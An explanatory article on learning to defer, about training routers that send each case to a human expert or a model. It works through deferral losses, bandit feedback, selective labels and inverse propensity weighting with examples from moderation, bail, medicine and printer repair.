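# Learning When to Rely on a Human or a Model from Partial Outcomes

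## Sending each case to a human or a model

Many organisations split decisions between people and software. A social network receives far more messages than its moderators can read, so a model judges most of them and people judge the rest. A hospital could do the same with chest X-rays. Every such arrangement needs a *router*, the rule that sends each case to either the model or a human. Sending a case to the human is called *deferral*. The human is called the *expert*, though researchers use that word for anything that can take over the decision, including another model.

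The human or model that receives a case decides it alone. *AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024), a survey of systems that mix human and machine decisions, distinguishes this arrangement from oversight, where a person looks at the model's answer and accepts or overrules it. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) similarly distinguishes delegation from merging two judgments into one. Delegation is the simpler problem because the human never sees the model's answer, so nobody has to work out how that answer would influence them.

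*Human-AI Collaboration with Bandit Feedback* (Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues, 2021) assigns each human decision a cost, C(x), which represents the time, resources or pay it requires and may differ from case to case. The cost would be high for medical specialists in a pandemic, and it can be zero where only the quality of the decision matters.

### Why route at all

Routing pays when the human and the model are good at different things. Suppose that half of a forum's doubtful messages are ironic and half are disguised spam, and that the moderator and the model have these (invented) records:

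| Kind of message | Human right | Model right | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ironic (half of cases) | 90% | 70% | Human |
| Disguised spam (half of cases) | 60% | 85% | Model |
| All messages | 75% | 77.5% | 87.5% with perfect routing |

The human alone scores 75%, the average of 90% and 60%. The model alone scores 77.5%. A router that sends every ironic message to the human and all the spam to the model scores 87.5%, the average of 90% and 85%. That is ten points better than the model alone, though neither the human nor the model has improved. This is called *complementarity*, which means that each is better on different cases, so good routing beats either one alone. Campagner and colleagues define the goal the same way, so a team that beats the human but falls short of the model does not qualify.

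An inaccurate router can be worse than no router. If it mistakes the kind of message every time, it sends irony to the model and spam to the human, and the team scores 65%. If it recognises the kind with probability q, equally well for both kinds, the team scores 65 + 22.5q per cent. It therefore has to be right more than 56% of the time to improve on having no router.

"Perfect" here also means the best possible with the information the router has. If the human's and the model's mistakes were independent within each kind of message, at least one of them would be right on 97% of the ironic messages and 94% of the spam. A router given only the kind of message cannot reach those accuracies, because it cannot identify which ironic messages the human gets wrong.

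On real tasks, routing may improve accuracy only slightly. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) collected answers from more than 420 people and from GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, to questions on general knowledge, long documents and the detection of deception. The model alone was right on 68.9% of the test questions, and a majority vote of the people was right on 49.9%. Routing by confidence raised accuracy to 69.3%. The people were right where the model was wrong on only 8.9% of items, so even perfect routing could have added no more than about nine points. The router could not identify those items from confidence scores because the model was about as confident when wrong as when right. The participants were recruited from an online panel, and specialists might well have correctly answered more of the questions the model got wrong,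 but a router would still need a way to tell when to rely on them.

### Learning to defer with an answer key

*Learning to defer* means training a router, often together with the model, so that the human and model perform well as a team. It grew out of rejection learning, in which a classifier may decline to answer but incurs a fixed penalty c each time. The classifier should answer only when its chance of being right is at least 1 − c, regardless of who handles the cases it declines.

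In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) argued that whether a model passes on a case should depend on how well the human would handle it. Their example is a model that screens for melanoma and is poor at spotting the non-pigmented form. Rejection learning would have the model pass those cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should answer even when it is uncertain. They therefore replaced the fixed penalty for passing with the loss the human would incur on the case, and showed that rejection learning is the special case in which that loss is constant.

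*Learning When to Rely on a Human or a Model from Partial Outcomes* tested its method on records of criminal defendants, where the task was to predict reoffending. The "human" was a second classifier with extra information, whose predictions were flipped 30% of the time for younger defendants. This made it less accurate overall than the model. The best deferring systems still beat both, and they deferred to the simulated human more often for older defendants, for whom it was reliable. The extra information was whether the defendant had reoffended violently, which reveals part of the answer, so the test shows that the mechanism works but is weak evidence of how much a real judge would add.

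Later work builds on the version in Mozannar and Sontag's *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020). Each row of its training data contains the case x, the right answer y, and the human's answer m, which is enough to check whether the human was right and whether the model would have been.

From such rows one can write down exactly what the team should minimise. Let r be 1 if the router defers and 0 if it keeps the case for the model. Let a be 1 if the model's answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, let b be the same for the human, and let c be the cost of asking. The *deferral loss* on the row is

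(1 − r) · a + r · (b + c)

and training aims for the model and router with the lowest average. The cost has to be in the same units as mistakes: c = 0.05 says that asking the human is as bad as one-twentieth of an error.

The best rule follows in two lines. On a case x, keeping it costs on average one minus the model's chance of being right. Deferring costs one minus the human's chance of being right, plus c. So the router should defer when

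(human's chance of being right on x) − c > (model's chance of being right on x).

Mozannar and Sontag prove this for c = 0, with a model that always gives the most likely answer; *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) states the version that includes c. In the forum example with c = 0.05, the human's 90% on irony becomes 85%, which is still above the model's 70%, so the router defers to the human. On spam, the human's 55% after subtracting c is below the model's 85%, so the router uses the model. When c is above 0.20, the router never defers.

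Mistakes in applying the rule matter little where the human and the model are about equally accurate. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) shows this for the parallel problem of passing cases from one classifier to another, where each wrong routing decision adds a loss proportional to the gap between the two error rates.

The deferral loss is hard to minimise directly. Models are usually fitted by adjusting their parameters in small steps that lower the loss. Here, most small steps change no answer or routing decision, so the loss stays flat until one of these changes and the loss jumps. *Who Should Predict?* (2023) proved that the problem is computationally hard even when the model and router are both simple linear rules. Researchers therefore minimise a *surrogate loss*, a smooth substitute that is easy to minimise and whose minimum ideally leads to the same decisions.

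Mozannar and Sontag build theirs by giving the classifier one extra output. Alongside a score for each possible answer it produces a score for "defer", and a standard formula turns the scores into positive numbers p that sum to one. The loss on a row is

−log p(right answer) − log p(defer),

where the second term counts only if the human was right on that row. Rows that the human got wrong therefore push the network towards the right answer and nothing else. Rows that the human got right pull it both ways, and the balance between the two pulls carries the information the router needs. At the minimum, each answer's p equals its true probability divided by (1 + the human's chance of being right), and p(defer) equals the human's chance of being right divided by the same number. The largest output then gives the best rule with no cost.

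In the forum example, the two answers to a yes-or-no question about an ironic message have probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30, and the human is right 90% of the time. Dividing these three numbers by their sum, 1.9, gives 0.37 and 0.16 for the answers and 0.47 for "defer", so the question goes to the human. For spam, the divisor is 1.6 and the outputs are 0.53, 0.09 and 0.38, so the model answers. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) builds in a fee by multiplying the second term by one minus the expert's mistake and fee combined, scaled to lie between zero and one.

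In one experiment, Mozannar and Sontag used CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs that crowdworkers had sorted into ten classes. A simulated annotator, whose answers were drawn from the crowdworkers' real ones, was right 95.2% of the time. Together, the annotator and the model reached 96.3%. The model classified about half of the images and got 99.2% of those right. A simpler method trains one network to classify images and another to predict whether the human will be right, then compares their confidence. It reached 95.1%, no better than the annotator alone.

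The surrogate's guarantee assumes that the network can represent any function. With a restricted class of models, minimising the surrogate may miss a perfect pair of model and router even when the class contains one. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) finds this weakness in this loss and in several losses derived from it. *Who Should Predict?* offers an exact algorithm and a new surrogate to address the weakness. More computing or a better surrogate can ease these optimisation problems, but neither removes the need for y on every row.

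### Learning by trying

Systems that learn while they operate are seldom told which action would have been best. The standard model for this problem is the *contextual bandit*, often illustrated with a news site. The site has some facts about each reader, such as her location and what she has read before, which form the *context*. It chooses one article to show her, which is the *action*, and records a *reward* of 1 if she clicks or 0 if she doesn't. Her response doesn't show whether she would have clicked on a different article. A *policy* is a rule that maps contexts to actions, so a router is a policy. In *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, Slivkins (2019) explains the name with a gambler who faces a row of slot machines, or one-armed bandits, that look alike but pay differently.

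A site sees a reward only for the article it shows, so if it always shows the one with the best record so far, it can stay wrong forever. Suppose article A draws clicks from 5% of readers and article B from 4%, but A happens to draw fewer than B in the first hour. The site switches to B, gathers no more evidence about A, and loses one click per hundred readers from then on. The remedy is *exploration*, which means choosing an action partly to learn from its outcome. The simplest method shows a random article to, say, one reader in twenty and the article with the best record to everyone else. This loses some clicks at first, because some of the random articles are poor, but gains clicks later.

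*Regret* measures how well a learner handles that trade. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, define it over T rounds as

regret(T) = expected total reward of the best choices − expected total reward of the learner.

Regret normally keeps growing, because a learner that explores keeps making some poor choices. For the site stuck on article B, regret grows in proportion to T, so the average loss per reader never falls. A system learns, in the precise sense, if its regret grows more slowly than T. Regret divided by T then shrinks towards zero, so the system's average reward per round approaches that of the best rule.

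Slivkins analyzes a simple method that shows each of two articles to N readers, then shows the one that did better to everybody else. The exploration loses at most about N clicks. The estimates after N readers are off by roughly 1/√N, so a wrong pick loses at most about that many clicks per later reader, or T/√N in all, where T is the total number of readers. Choosing N to balance the two losses gives regret (the total clicks lost compared with always showing the better article) of order T^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. Methods that drop an article as soon as the evidence against it is strong enough reduce this to order √T. With a million readers, and ignoring constants, the loss falls from a hundredth of a click per reader to a thousandth.

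A regret bound guarantees good performance only if the rule it compares against performs well. In the forum example, a learner could have vanishing average regret against the better of "always ask the human" and "always use the model" and still score 77.5%, ten points below routing by kind of message. Using context also helps in practice. On a log of over 33 million events from Yahoo's front page, the algorithm that Li and colleagues proposed drew 12.5% more clicks than a standard bandit algorithm that ignored who the reader was.

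Routing can be treated as a contextual bandit problem. The case is the context, "model" and "human" are the actions, and the reward is 1 for a correct decision, minus the cost of asking. In news recommendation, the reward is a click, which arrives within moments and needs no judge. The decisions that people most want to share between humans and models rarely provide such immediate and clear feedback. Gao and colleagues point out that a prisoner's rearrest can be observed only if someone released the prisoner, and that evidence of child maltreatment may appear only if someone opened an investigation. Records in these settings show what people decided and some of what followed, but not which decision was correct. The router therefore has to learn where the human beats the model without being told who was right.

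## What is observed: full labels, one outcome or none

To tell from a past case whether the human or the model should have handled it, a system needs to know how each one's decision would have turned out. Half of this is easy. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, points out that anyone can run a model on an old case to see what it would have decided, though nobody can rerun a loan officer. How the model's decision would have turned out is harder to learn, and what the system gets to see varies from task to task. Seven arrangements cover most of the research:

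| Arrangement | What the learner sees | What stays hidden | A real task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Full labels | The right answer and every expert's answer | Nothing the router needs | Chest X-rays that a panel has settled and each radiologist has also read alone |
| 2. Few expert answers | The right answer always, an expert's answer on a few cases | Most of the expert's answers | A new radiologist joining a hospital that has an archive of diagnosed X-rays |
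| 3. Chosen route only | How the chosen human or model did | How the other would have done | Setting a customer's discount, by software or by a salesperson |
| 4. Review-only feedback | The right answer, if a human reviewed the case | Whether the model was right when it decided alone | Moderating posts, most of which no moderator reads |
| 5. Selective labels | An outcome, if the decision was of one kind | What would have followed the other kind | Lending, where only a granted loan can be repaid |
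| 6. Bought answers | The outcome always, an expert's answer only for a fee | The answers nobody bought | Predicting temperatures with the help of paid forecasts |
| 7. Logged data | The human's action and what followed | What any other action would have led to | Hospital records of treatments and recoveries |

Some of these tasks have a right answer regardless of what anyone decides, and others don't. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023), a paper on the labels used to train decision tools, makes this distinction. For example, whether an X-ray shows a clouded lung doesn't depend on what the reader decides. Once a panel has agreed on the answer, one can use it to score any human or model, including models not yet built. But a patient's recovery depends on the treatment, so one can't tell from recovery after one drug what would have happened with another.

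The number of possible answers also affects how much the system learns from an outcome. In the setting that Dang and colleagues study, the third in the table, a system that answers a case itself learns only whether it was right. On a yes-or-no question, this reveals the right answer, so only the expert's answer is missing. With ten possible answers, a system that was wrong still has nine left to consider. Bought answers are easier to learn from. In the weather example from *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026), buying a forecast doesn't change the weather and the temperature arrives every day, so the system can always calculate its own error, even on days when it relied on someone else.

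### Right answers, but few from the expert

Full labels take a lot of work to collect because each new expert has to label the whole training set. In *Learning to Defer with Limited Expert Predictions*, Hemmer, Thede and colleagues (2023) ask the expert about a few cases and predict the expert's answers for the rest.

Their method first trains a network on the correct answers for all the images, without using the expert's answers. This network learns to turn each image into a short list of numbers that captures what matters for the task. A second, much smaller model uses those numbers to predict whether the expert will be right or wrong. It trains on the few images the expert has read and also on unread ones. When it is confident about an unread image, its prediction becomes the training target for a heavily altered copy of that image. The method then fills in an expert answer for every image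 the expert never saw, using the correct answer if the small model predicts the expert would be right and a random wrong answer otherwise. Any standard deferral algorithm can train on the completed dataset.

Hemmer and colleagues tried this with three such algorithms, including Mozannar and Sontag's. One test used photographs in 20 classes and simulated experts. The other used chest X-rays and a real radiologist's recorded readings of whether the lungs were clouded. Six expert answers per class (120 for the photographs and 12 for the X-rays) were enough for the expert and model together to do better than either alone. On average, the systems reached 98.96% of the accuracy they had when trained on all the expert's answers.

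The missing one per cent can matter, because a loss of that size would have erased nearly all of the team's gain over the annotator in Mozannar and Sontag's experiment with crowdworkers' labels. The shortcut also widened differences in accuracy between patients' age groups by 0.8 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the algorithm, although Hemmer and colleagues saw no systematic worsening across age and gender together.

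*No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) assigns cases to experts without a trained router. The model produces a set of plausible answers instead of one, and ambiguous cases go to the expert best suited to them, based on a small test of each expert. The method needed up to 91.3% fewer expert answers than learned routers, and matched or outperformed them when data were scarce.

In *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025) consider several experts and decide case by case whether an expert's answer is worth requesting. Their algorithm goes through the labelled cases in order and keeps a list of the routers that might still be the best. On each case it picks an expert at random and finds the largest gap between any two listed routers in the part of the surrogate loss that the expert's answer affects. This gap, scaled to lie between zero and one, is the probability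 of asking the expert. When the routers nearly agree, the answer would add little information, so the algorithm usually doesn't ask.

The algorithm weights each answer it requests by one divided by the probability of having picked and asked that expert. This keeps its estimate of every router's loss right on average, and it removes routers whose estimated losses are too far above the lowest. If the best router has a surrogate loss of zero and at least one expert is right on every case, the number of questions over T cases grows roughly as √T, whereas the usual method asks every expert about every case. If even the best router has some loss, the bound on the number of questions gains a term proportional to T.

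On ten public datasets, the resulting routers were about as accurate as those trained on every expert's answers. The algorithm used about 35 to 40% of the answers on two-class tasks and under 30% on tasks with more classes. Much of this saving comes from the algorithm's design, because it queries at most one expert per case. It could therefore use at most half the answers on the two-class tasks, which had two experts, and less than 4% on the task of recognising 26 letters, which had 26. The experts were also simulated. Each was always right on one class and guessed on the others, whereas people's skills would probably be divided much less cleanly.

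DeSalvo and colleagues hold that it is misleading to treat picking one expert per case and seeing only that expert's answer as a contextual bandit problem, despite the resemblance. A bandit algorithm is designed to maximize reward while it learns, whereas they want a good router at the end, regardless of how well the experts do in the meantime. An algorithm with low regret could keep choosing the best expert for each kind of case and never gather the varied answers that a good router needs. It would also have to consult an expert in every round. Adding an "ask nobody" action would remove that requirement, but the action's reward would have to include the value of whatever the system failed to learn by not asking.

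The reward for asking is also hard to define. If it is the expert's accuracy, the algorithm will favour accurate experts, even though a weak expert's wrong answer may rule out a bad router. This objection holds for training on an archive, where the right answers are already recorded and nobody acts on the experts' replies. In a live system, each query also decides a real case, so mistakes made while learning hurt someone and it makes sense to count total reward.

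### What working systems record

Both of these methods need the right answer to every training case and the freedom to choose which cases the experts see. Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, argue that real operations often provide neither. In their example, a model screens thousands of online purchases a day for fraud, and analysts review only the small fraction, perhaps 5%, that the model is least sure about. Standard learning to defer would need an analyst's verdict on every purchase.

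Mozannar and Sontag had suggested getting round this by modelling the analysts' behaviour on the cases they reviewed and using the model to fill in the others. Leitão and colleagues object that the reviewed cases are the hard ones, so they give little basis for guessing what an analyst would say about an easy one. If they are right, a firm that already sends its uncertain cases to people can't use the resulting records to train a better router. For the same reason, a learned router can't be retrained on its own records when fraudsters change their tactics, since it too will have sent people a skewed selection. Collecting full labels takes even more work with several analysts, because each would have to judge every case, so a team of ten would get through a tenth of its normal load.

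Hemmer and colleagues' later results answer only part of this. They drew the expert's images at random, with equal numbers from each class, which is the kind of sample that Leitão and colleagues say is missing. A firm could create one by giving its analysts some random purchases to review. If the X-ray result carried over, a few dozen might be enough, although very few of them would be fraudulent. No sample of this kind can show whether the purchases the firm declined were fraudulent, because fraud is confirmed only when a purchase goes through.

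### Outcomes that follow only one kind of decision

Outcomes that exist only when the decision-maker chose a particular option are called *selective labels*. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), which introduced the term, gives the example of bail, where a defendant can fail to return to court only if a judge has released him. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) describes the same problem in screening calls to child-maltreatment hotlines, and *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists other examples from diagnostic testing, hiring, financial auditing and wildlife conservation.

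Selective labels provide evidence about only some of the disagreements between a human and a model. D'Amour encountered this problem while advising a company that made very small loans. If the loan officer approved a loan that the software would have rejected, he could use the repayment record to check which was right. He couldn't check the software when it would have approved a loan that the officer rejected, because there was no loan to repay.

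Bail decisions in Dane County, Wisconsin, give an idea of the scale. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, compared a judge's decisions with the recommendations of a formula based on age and criminal history. In these 943 cases the judge did not see the recommendation:

| | Formula: release without deposit | Formula: cash bail |
|---|---|---|
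| Judge: release without deposit | 510 | 195 |
| Judge: cash bail | 89 | 149 |

The judge and the formula agreed in 659 cases, where replacing the judge with the formula would have changed nothing. They differed in 284. In 195 of those, the judge released someone without bail when the formula advised bail, and what the person did next shows who was right. In the other 89, the judge set bail and the formula would not have. Some of these people will have paid and gone free, but their behavior doesn't show what they would have done with no money at stake.

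The formula made 89 more mistakes than the judge on this group if he was right about all 89 cases, and 89 fewer if he was wrong about all of them. These extremes are 178 mistakes apart, or 19 percentage points of error over the 943 cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues narrowed the range by adding cases from the same trial in which the judge had seen the recommendation. They could then conclude that the formula alone made significantly more errors than the judge about both missed court dates and new violent crimes. It tended to recommend bail for too many people who would have stayed out of trouble.

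That result concerns replacing the judge for every defendant. Training a router requires finding the defendants for whom the formula is better, which means dividing the 195 informative cases into still smaller groups. The cases with outcomes may also be a poor guide to those without. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that the standard corrections for a skewed sample often fail here, even when the record contains everything the judge knew. If judges always detain a certain kind of defendant, giving extra weight to the people they released adds no information about that kind. The record may well be incomplete too, because, as *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) notes, a judge can act on things that nobody wrote down.

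### The agreement problem

In the bail records, one outcome can show whether two decisions were correct. If a released defendant returns to court, the judge was right and the formula that recommended bail was wrong. Medical treatment records don't allow this, because a patient's response to one drug is not direct evidence of how they would respond to another.

In a log of 1,000 patients, a fixed model might choose the same treatment as the doctor for 800. The log records how the model's choice worked out for those 800, but routing them to the model could only save the doctor's time, because their treatment would be the same. Routing can affect what happens to patients only in the other 200 cases, and there the log lacks the outcome of the model's choice. The log therefore contains no case that shows whether the model would have done better or worse than the doctor.

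The same gap appears in the formula that Gao and colleagues use to train a router on such a log. The formula multiplies the model's credit for each row by the probability that the model would have taken the recorded action. If the model always makes the same choice on the same case, this probability is either one or zero, so the model gets no credit on any row where its choice differs from the human's. The formula compensates by giving extra weight to rows where the two choices match, so that they also represent the rows where they don't.

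This works only if some patients' outcomes can be used to estimate others'. Suppose that 100 patients have similar records and the model would give all of them drug A. The doctors gave drug A to 80, of whom 60 recovered, and drug B to 20, of whom 12 recovered. The recovery rate under the doctors' choices is 72%. Of the patients who took drug A, 75% recovered, so 75% is the best estimate of the recovery rate under the model's choices. The difference comes from the 20 patients on drug B, of whom 12 recovered and about 15 would have recovered on drug A.

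Twenty patients are too few to be sure of that. The two drugs' recovery rates differ by 15 percentage points, and the typical chance error in a comparison of this size is about 12. If the log's 1,000 patients were made up of ten such groups, combining them would cut the error to about 4 points, and the difference would be convincing.

But wider pools can hide the differences that make routing worthwhile. Someone who pooled the forum's ironic messages with its disguised spam would find the model slightly more accurate than the moderator and would send them all to the model.

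Pooling also assumes that the doctors gave drug A to some patients of every kind, and that those who got drug B were no sicker than their records show. If the doctors kept drug B for patients who looked frail, and nobody recorded frailty, then 75% overstates how often drug A would have worked for them. The router would then take these patients away from doctors who had chosen well.

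## Learning a router and a model from past human decisions

*Inverse propensity weighting* uses a log of human decisions to estimate how a model's decisions would have turned out. An action's *propensity* is the probability that the past decision-maker would take it on a given case. The method divides each logged outcome by the propensity of the action that led to it, so that actions the humans rarely took are not underrepresented in the estimate.

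### Weighting the log

In an invented example, a help-desk technician responds to each office printer fault by either resetting the printer or fitting a new part. The reward is 1 if the printer works the next day and 0 if it doesn't. In 100 logged paper jams, the technicians fitted a new part 20 times, and 14 of those printers worked. The propensity of fitting a new part is therefore 0.2, so each success counts as 1/0.2 = 5 when valuing the rule "always fit a new part". The 14 successes add up to 70, so the rule's estimated value is 70/100 = 0.70.

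Dividing 14 by 20 gives the same answer with less trouble. The weights start to matter when the technicians treat different faults differently, as they do in the desk's full log:

| Fault | Cases | Resets that worked | New parts that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper jams | 200 | 80 of 160 | 28 of 40 |
| Connection faults | 200 | 171 of 190 | 2 of 10 |

New parts worked in 30 of 50 cases, or 60%, but 40 of those cases were jams, which make up only half of all faults. The weighted estimate is (28/0.2 + 2/0.05)/400 = 0.45. This is the correct success rate for a desk that always fits a new part, because it is halfway between the 70% rate for jams and the 20% rate for other faults.

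With two kinds of fault, we can get 0.45 by averaging each kind separately. Real records have dozens of entries per case, and hardly any two cases are alike, so there may be no matching cases to average. Weighting, by contrast, requires only a propensity for each row.

To see why they work, let h(a | x) be the propensity of action a on case x, m(a | x) the probability that the model would take that action, and R(x, a) the average reward that follows it. The model's value on the case is

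sum over actions of m(a | x) · R(x, a) = sum over actions of h(a | x) · [m(a | x) / h(a | x)] · R(x, a)

The right-hand side only multiplies and divides by h. This makes it a sum weighted by h, which is an average over the actions that humans chose, and the log is a sample of those actions. We can therefore estimate the model's value by weighting each row's recorded reward by w = m(a | x) / h(a | x) and averaging over the log. If the model always takes the same action on the same case, w is 1/h in rows where the human took that action and zero in all other rows.

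The derivation requires three assumptions. *Consistency* means that the recorded outcome is the one that would have followed if the model had taken the same action. A reset that worked because the technician also jiggled the cable would violate it. *Ignorability* means that, among cases with the same record, the human's choice is unrelated to how the case would have gone under either action. It fails if technicians fit new parts in the printers that sound worst and nobody logs the noise. Gao and colleagues point out that data alone generally can't establish ignorability, so someone who knows the work has to judge whether it holds. *Overlap* means that, for every kind of case, the humans sometimes took each action the model might take.

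### The team objective

Gao and colleagues build these weights into a single objective for a team. Let d(x) be the router's probability of sending case x to a human, C(x) the cost of the human's time, and R the recorded reward. Each row of the log contributes

d(x) · (R − C(x)) + (1 − d(x)) · w · R

and training looks for the highest total.

The first term, the human's share, uses the raw reward minus the cost, because the log already records how well humans do on such cases. It requires neither propensities nor ignorability, because if the technicians listen to the printer, their success rate includes whatever they gain by listening. It assumes that future humans will decide as past ones did. Gao and colleagues think this is likely in their setting, because the humans never see the model's answers and so have less reason to change how they decide.

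The second term is the model's share, and it needs the weights. Suppose a technician's time costs 0.05 and the model always orders a new part. A jam that a technician reset successfully adds 0.95 to the total if the router sends it to a human and nothing if the router sends it to the model. A jam that a new part fixed adds 0.95 if it goes to a human and 5 if it goes to the model, because in the model's term it also stands for four jams that technicians reset.

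The oddities cancel in the total. For example, if a router sends all jams to this model and all connection faults to the technicians, the model's share is 28 × 5 = 140. The technicians fixed 173 of the 200 connection faults, and subtracting 10 for their time leaves 163. The total is 303 over 400 cases, or 0.7575 per case.

During training, d and m are probabilities, so a small change in either one changes the total slightly. This avoids the flat regions that make the deferral loss hard to minimise. When the system is used, both become definite choices.

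### Estimated propensities and heavy weights

Unlike a website, which can record the probability with which its software showed each article, technicians don't record the probability of each action they take, so someone has to estimate these propensities. Gao and colleagues train a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to predict the human's action from the case, and use its probabilities in place of h.

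Any error in the estimated propensity changes the model's estimated value but not the human's, so it biases the routing. If the forest puts the propensity of a new part on a jam at 0.1 instead of 0.2, the rule "always fit a new part" seems to fix 1.4 printers per jam. If the forest puts it at 0.4, the rule seems to fix only 0.35, and the router sends the jams to technicians, whose value after costs is 0.49.

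A classifier can predict actions accurately and still estimate their propensities badly. If it predicts a reset for every connection fault, it is right 95% of the time, whether it gives new parts a probability of 0.05 or 0.01. But the weight on new parts is 20 with a probability of 0.05 and 100 with a probability of 0.01.

Even when the propensities are exact, chance can change the estimate a lot. The estimate of 0.70 for new parts on 100 jams depends on 14 rows, and if three of those repairs had failed, it would have been 0.55. Its standard error, the typical size of such chance errors, is 0.17, compared with 0.05 for the technicians' own success rate on the same jams. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (Swaminathan and Joachims, 2015) shows that the variance of the weighted estimate has no upper limit, because the estimate can be arbitrarily far off when a propensity is near zero.

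The common remedy is to *clip*, or truncate, the weights by replacing any weight above a limit with the limit. Gao and colleagues set the limit at 10, which affects a model's firm choice wherever the humans made that choice less than one time in ten. On connection faults, clipping lowers the weight of a new part from 20 to 10 and its estimated success rate from 20% to 10%. This does no harm, because nobody should fit new parts there. But if a repair always worked and the technicians tried it on one case in fifty, clipping would lower its weight from 50 to 10 and its estimated success rate from 100% to 20%. The router would then probably leave those cases with the technicians.

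When rewards are positive, clipping can only lower the model's estimated value, so it favours the human. The effect is strongest where the model chooses actions that humans rarely chose, which is also where a router can gain the most from using the model, if the model is right.

Swaminathan and Joachims penalize uncertainty. In terms of rewards, they rank rules by estimated value minus some multiple of the standard error. On the 100 jams, subtracting one standard error leaves 0.53 for new parts and 0.44 for resets. Subtracting two leaves 0.35 for new parts and 0.38 for resets, and lowers the technicians' value from 0.49 to 0.39. A router this cautious would give the jams to the technicians, although new parts have by far the highest estimated value. Computing the penalty also requires a pass over all the data, which *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion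 Models* (2025) describes as a poor fit for large logs. A later variant estimates the penalty from random samples.

### Models that copy the log

A flexible model can also exploit the weights, less obviously, by memorising past decisions. Suppose the records are detailed enough to tell all 100 jams apart, and the model memorises what the technician did on each. Its choice then matches the technician's in every row. The 40 successful resets count as 40/0.8 = 50 and the 14 successful parts as 14/0.2 = 70, so the estimated value is 120/100 = 1.20, although technicians making the same choices fixed only 54 of the 100 printers. The estimate is too high because the weights average two instead of one. This is called *propensity overfitting*, and it gets worse with larger networks, which memorise more easily.

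One cure is to subtract a constant, the *baseline*, from every reward before weighting and add it back to the average afterwards. A rule whose weights average one keeps the same value. A rule that copies the log loses its advantage, but too high a baseline rewards the opposite trick, which is to avoid every recorded action. For the 100 jams, the estimates are:

| Baseline | Copy every recorded action | Avoid every recorded action | Always fit a new part |
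|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

Of the five baselines, only 0.6 ranks the best rule first. Gao and colleagues searched over the same five values on their training data. In a human-model team, the baseline must also be subtracted from the human's reward, or the router will undervalue the model by that amount.

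Another fix is the *self-normalised* estimator, which divides the weighted rewards by the sum of the weights instead of the number of cases. *Distributionally Robust Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2019) describes it as a response to propensity overfitting. With this estimator, the model that copies the log scores 120/200 = 0.60. The estimator also removes some of the error due to chance. If the true propensity of a new part is 0.2 but the technicians happened to fit 25, of which 18 worked, the plain formula gives 0.90, while self-normalising gives 18/25, or 0.72.

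The router can overfit too, even with a fixed model. If the model always orders a new part and the router can tell the 100 jams apart, the router can send the 14 jams that a new part fixed to the model, for 5 points each, and the 40 that a reset fixed to the technicians, for 0.95 each. It can also send all the failures to the model, where they count as zero. The total is 108 points, or 1.08 per jam. On new jams, this router could average no better than 0.70, because it has learned which rows in the data turned out well but not which kinds of fault the model or the technicians handle better.

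Such a score is a poor guide to future cases, so the final check needs rows that weren't used in training. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) formally states that the weighted estimate is unbiased only if the rule being evaluated doesn't depend on the rows used to evaluate it. Rows are hard to spare for this check when the informative ones are scarce. For example, half of the 100 jams would contain about ten new parts.

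### Training the model first or both together

The team objective allows two ways of training. *Two-stage training* first fits the model to maximize the weighted reward on its own, then holds the model fixed and fits the router. *Joint training* fits the model and router together to maximize the team's reward.

The choice matters when the model is too simple to do well everywhere. Suppose that the printer model can apply only one action to all faults, and that jams and connection faults are equally common. The rewards per case, taken from the log above, are:

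| Fault | Model always resets | Model always fits a new part | Technician, after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper jams | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Connection faults | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.815 |
| All faults | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.6525 |

Two-stage training first selects the model that resets everything, because it scores 0.70 on its own and the alternative scores 0.45. This model beats the technician by 0.01 on jams and by 0.085 on connection faults, so the router sends every case to the model, and the team scores 0.70.

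Joint training finds a better team. It picks the new-parts model, which is by far the worse model on its own, and sends the connection faults to the technicians. The model's poor performance on those faults therefore doesn't hurt the team, which earns (0.70 + 0.815)/2 = 0.7575. This team stays ahead until a technician's time costs more than 0.165 per case.

A model that could choose a different action for each kind of fault would fit new parts for jams, reset the rest and earn 0.80 without a technician. Joint training would then add nothing, because a model that takes the best action on every case is the best one to pair with any router. The advantage of joint training over two-stage training comes from the model's limits, which a larger model could often remove. But a larger model can also memorise the log more easily, so a small log may be a reason to keep the model simple.

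Gao and colleagues illustrate the same argument with a picture. Their model has to separate patients who will comply with a treatment from those who won't, but it can only draw a straight line between them. The human can draw a curve that classifies every patient correctly, but using the human has a cost. If the model is trained alone, its line is a compromise that misclassifies patients on both sides, and the router may then send every patient to the human despite the cost. If the model and router are trained together, the line only has to be right for some of the patients, because the human handles the others.

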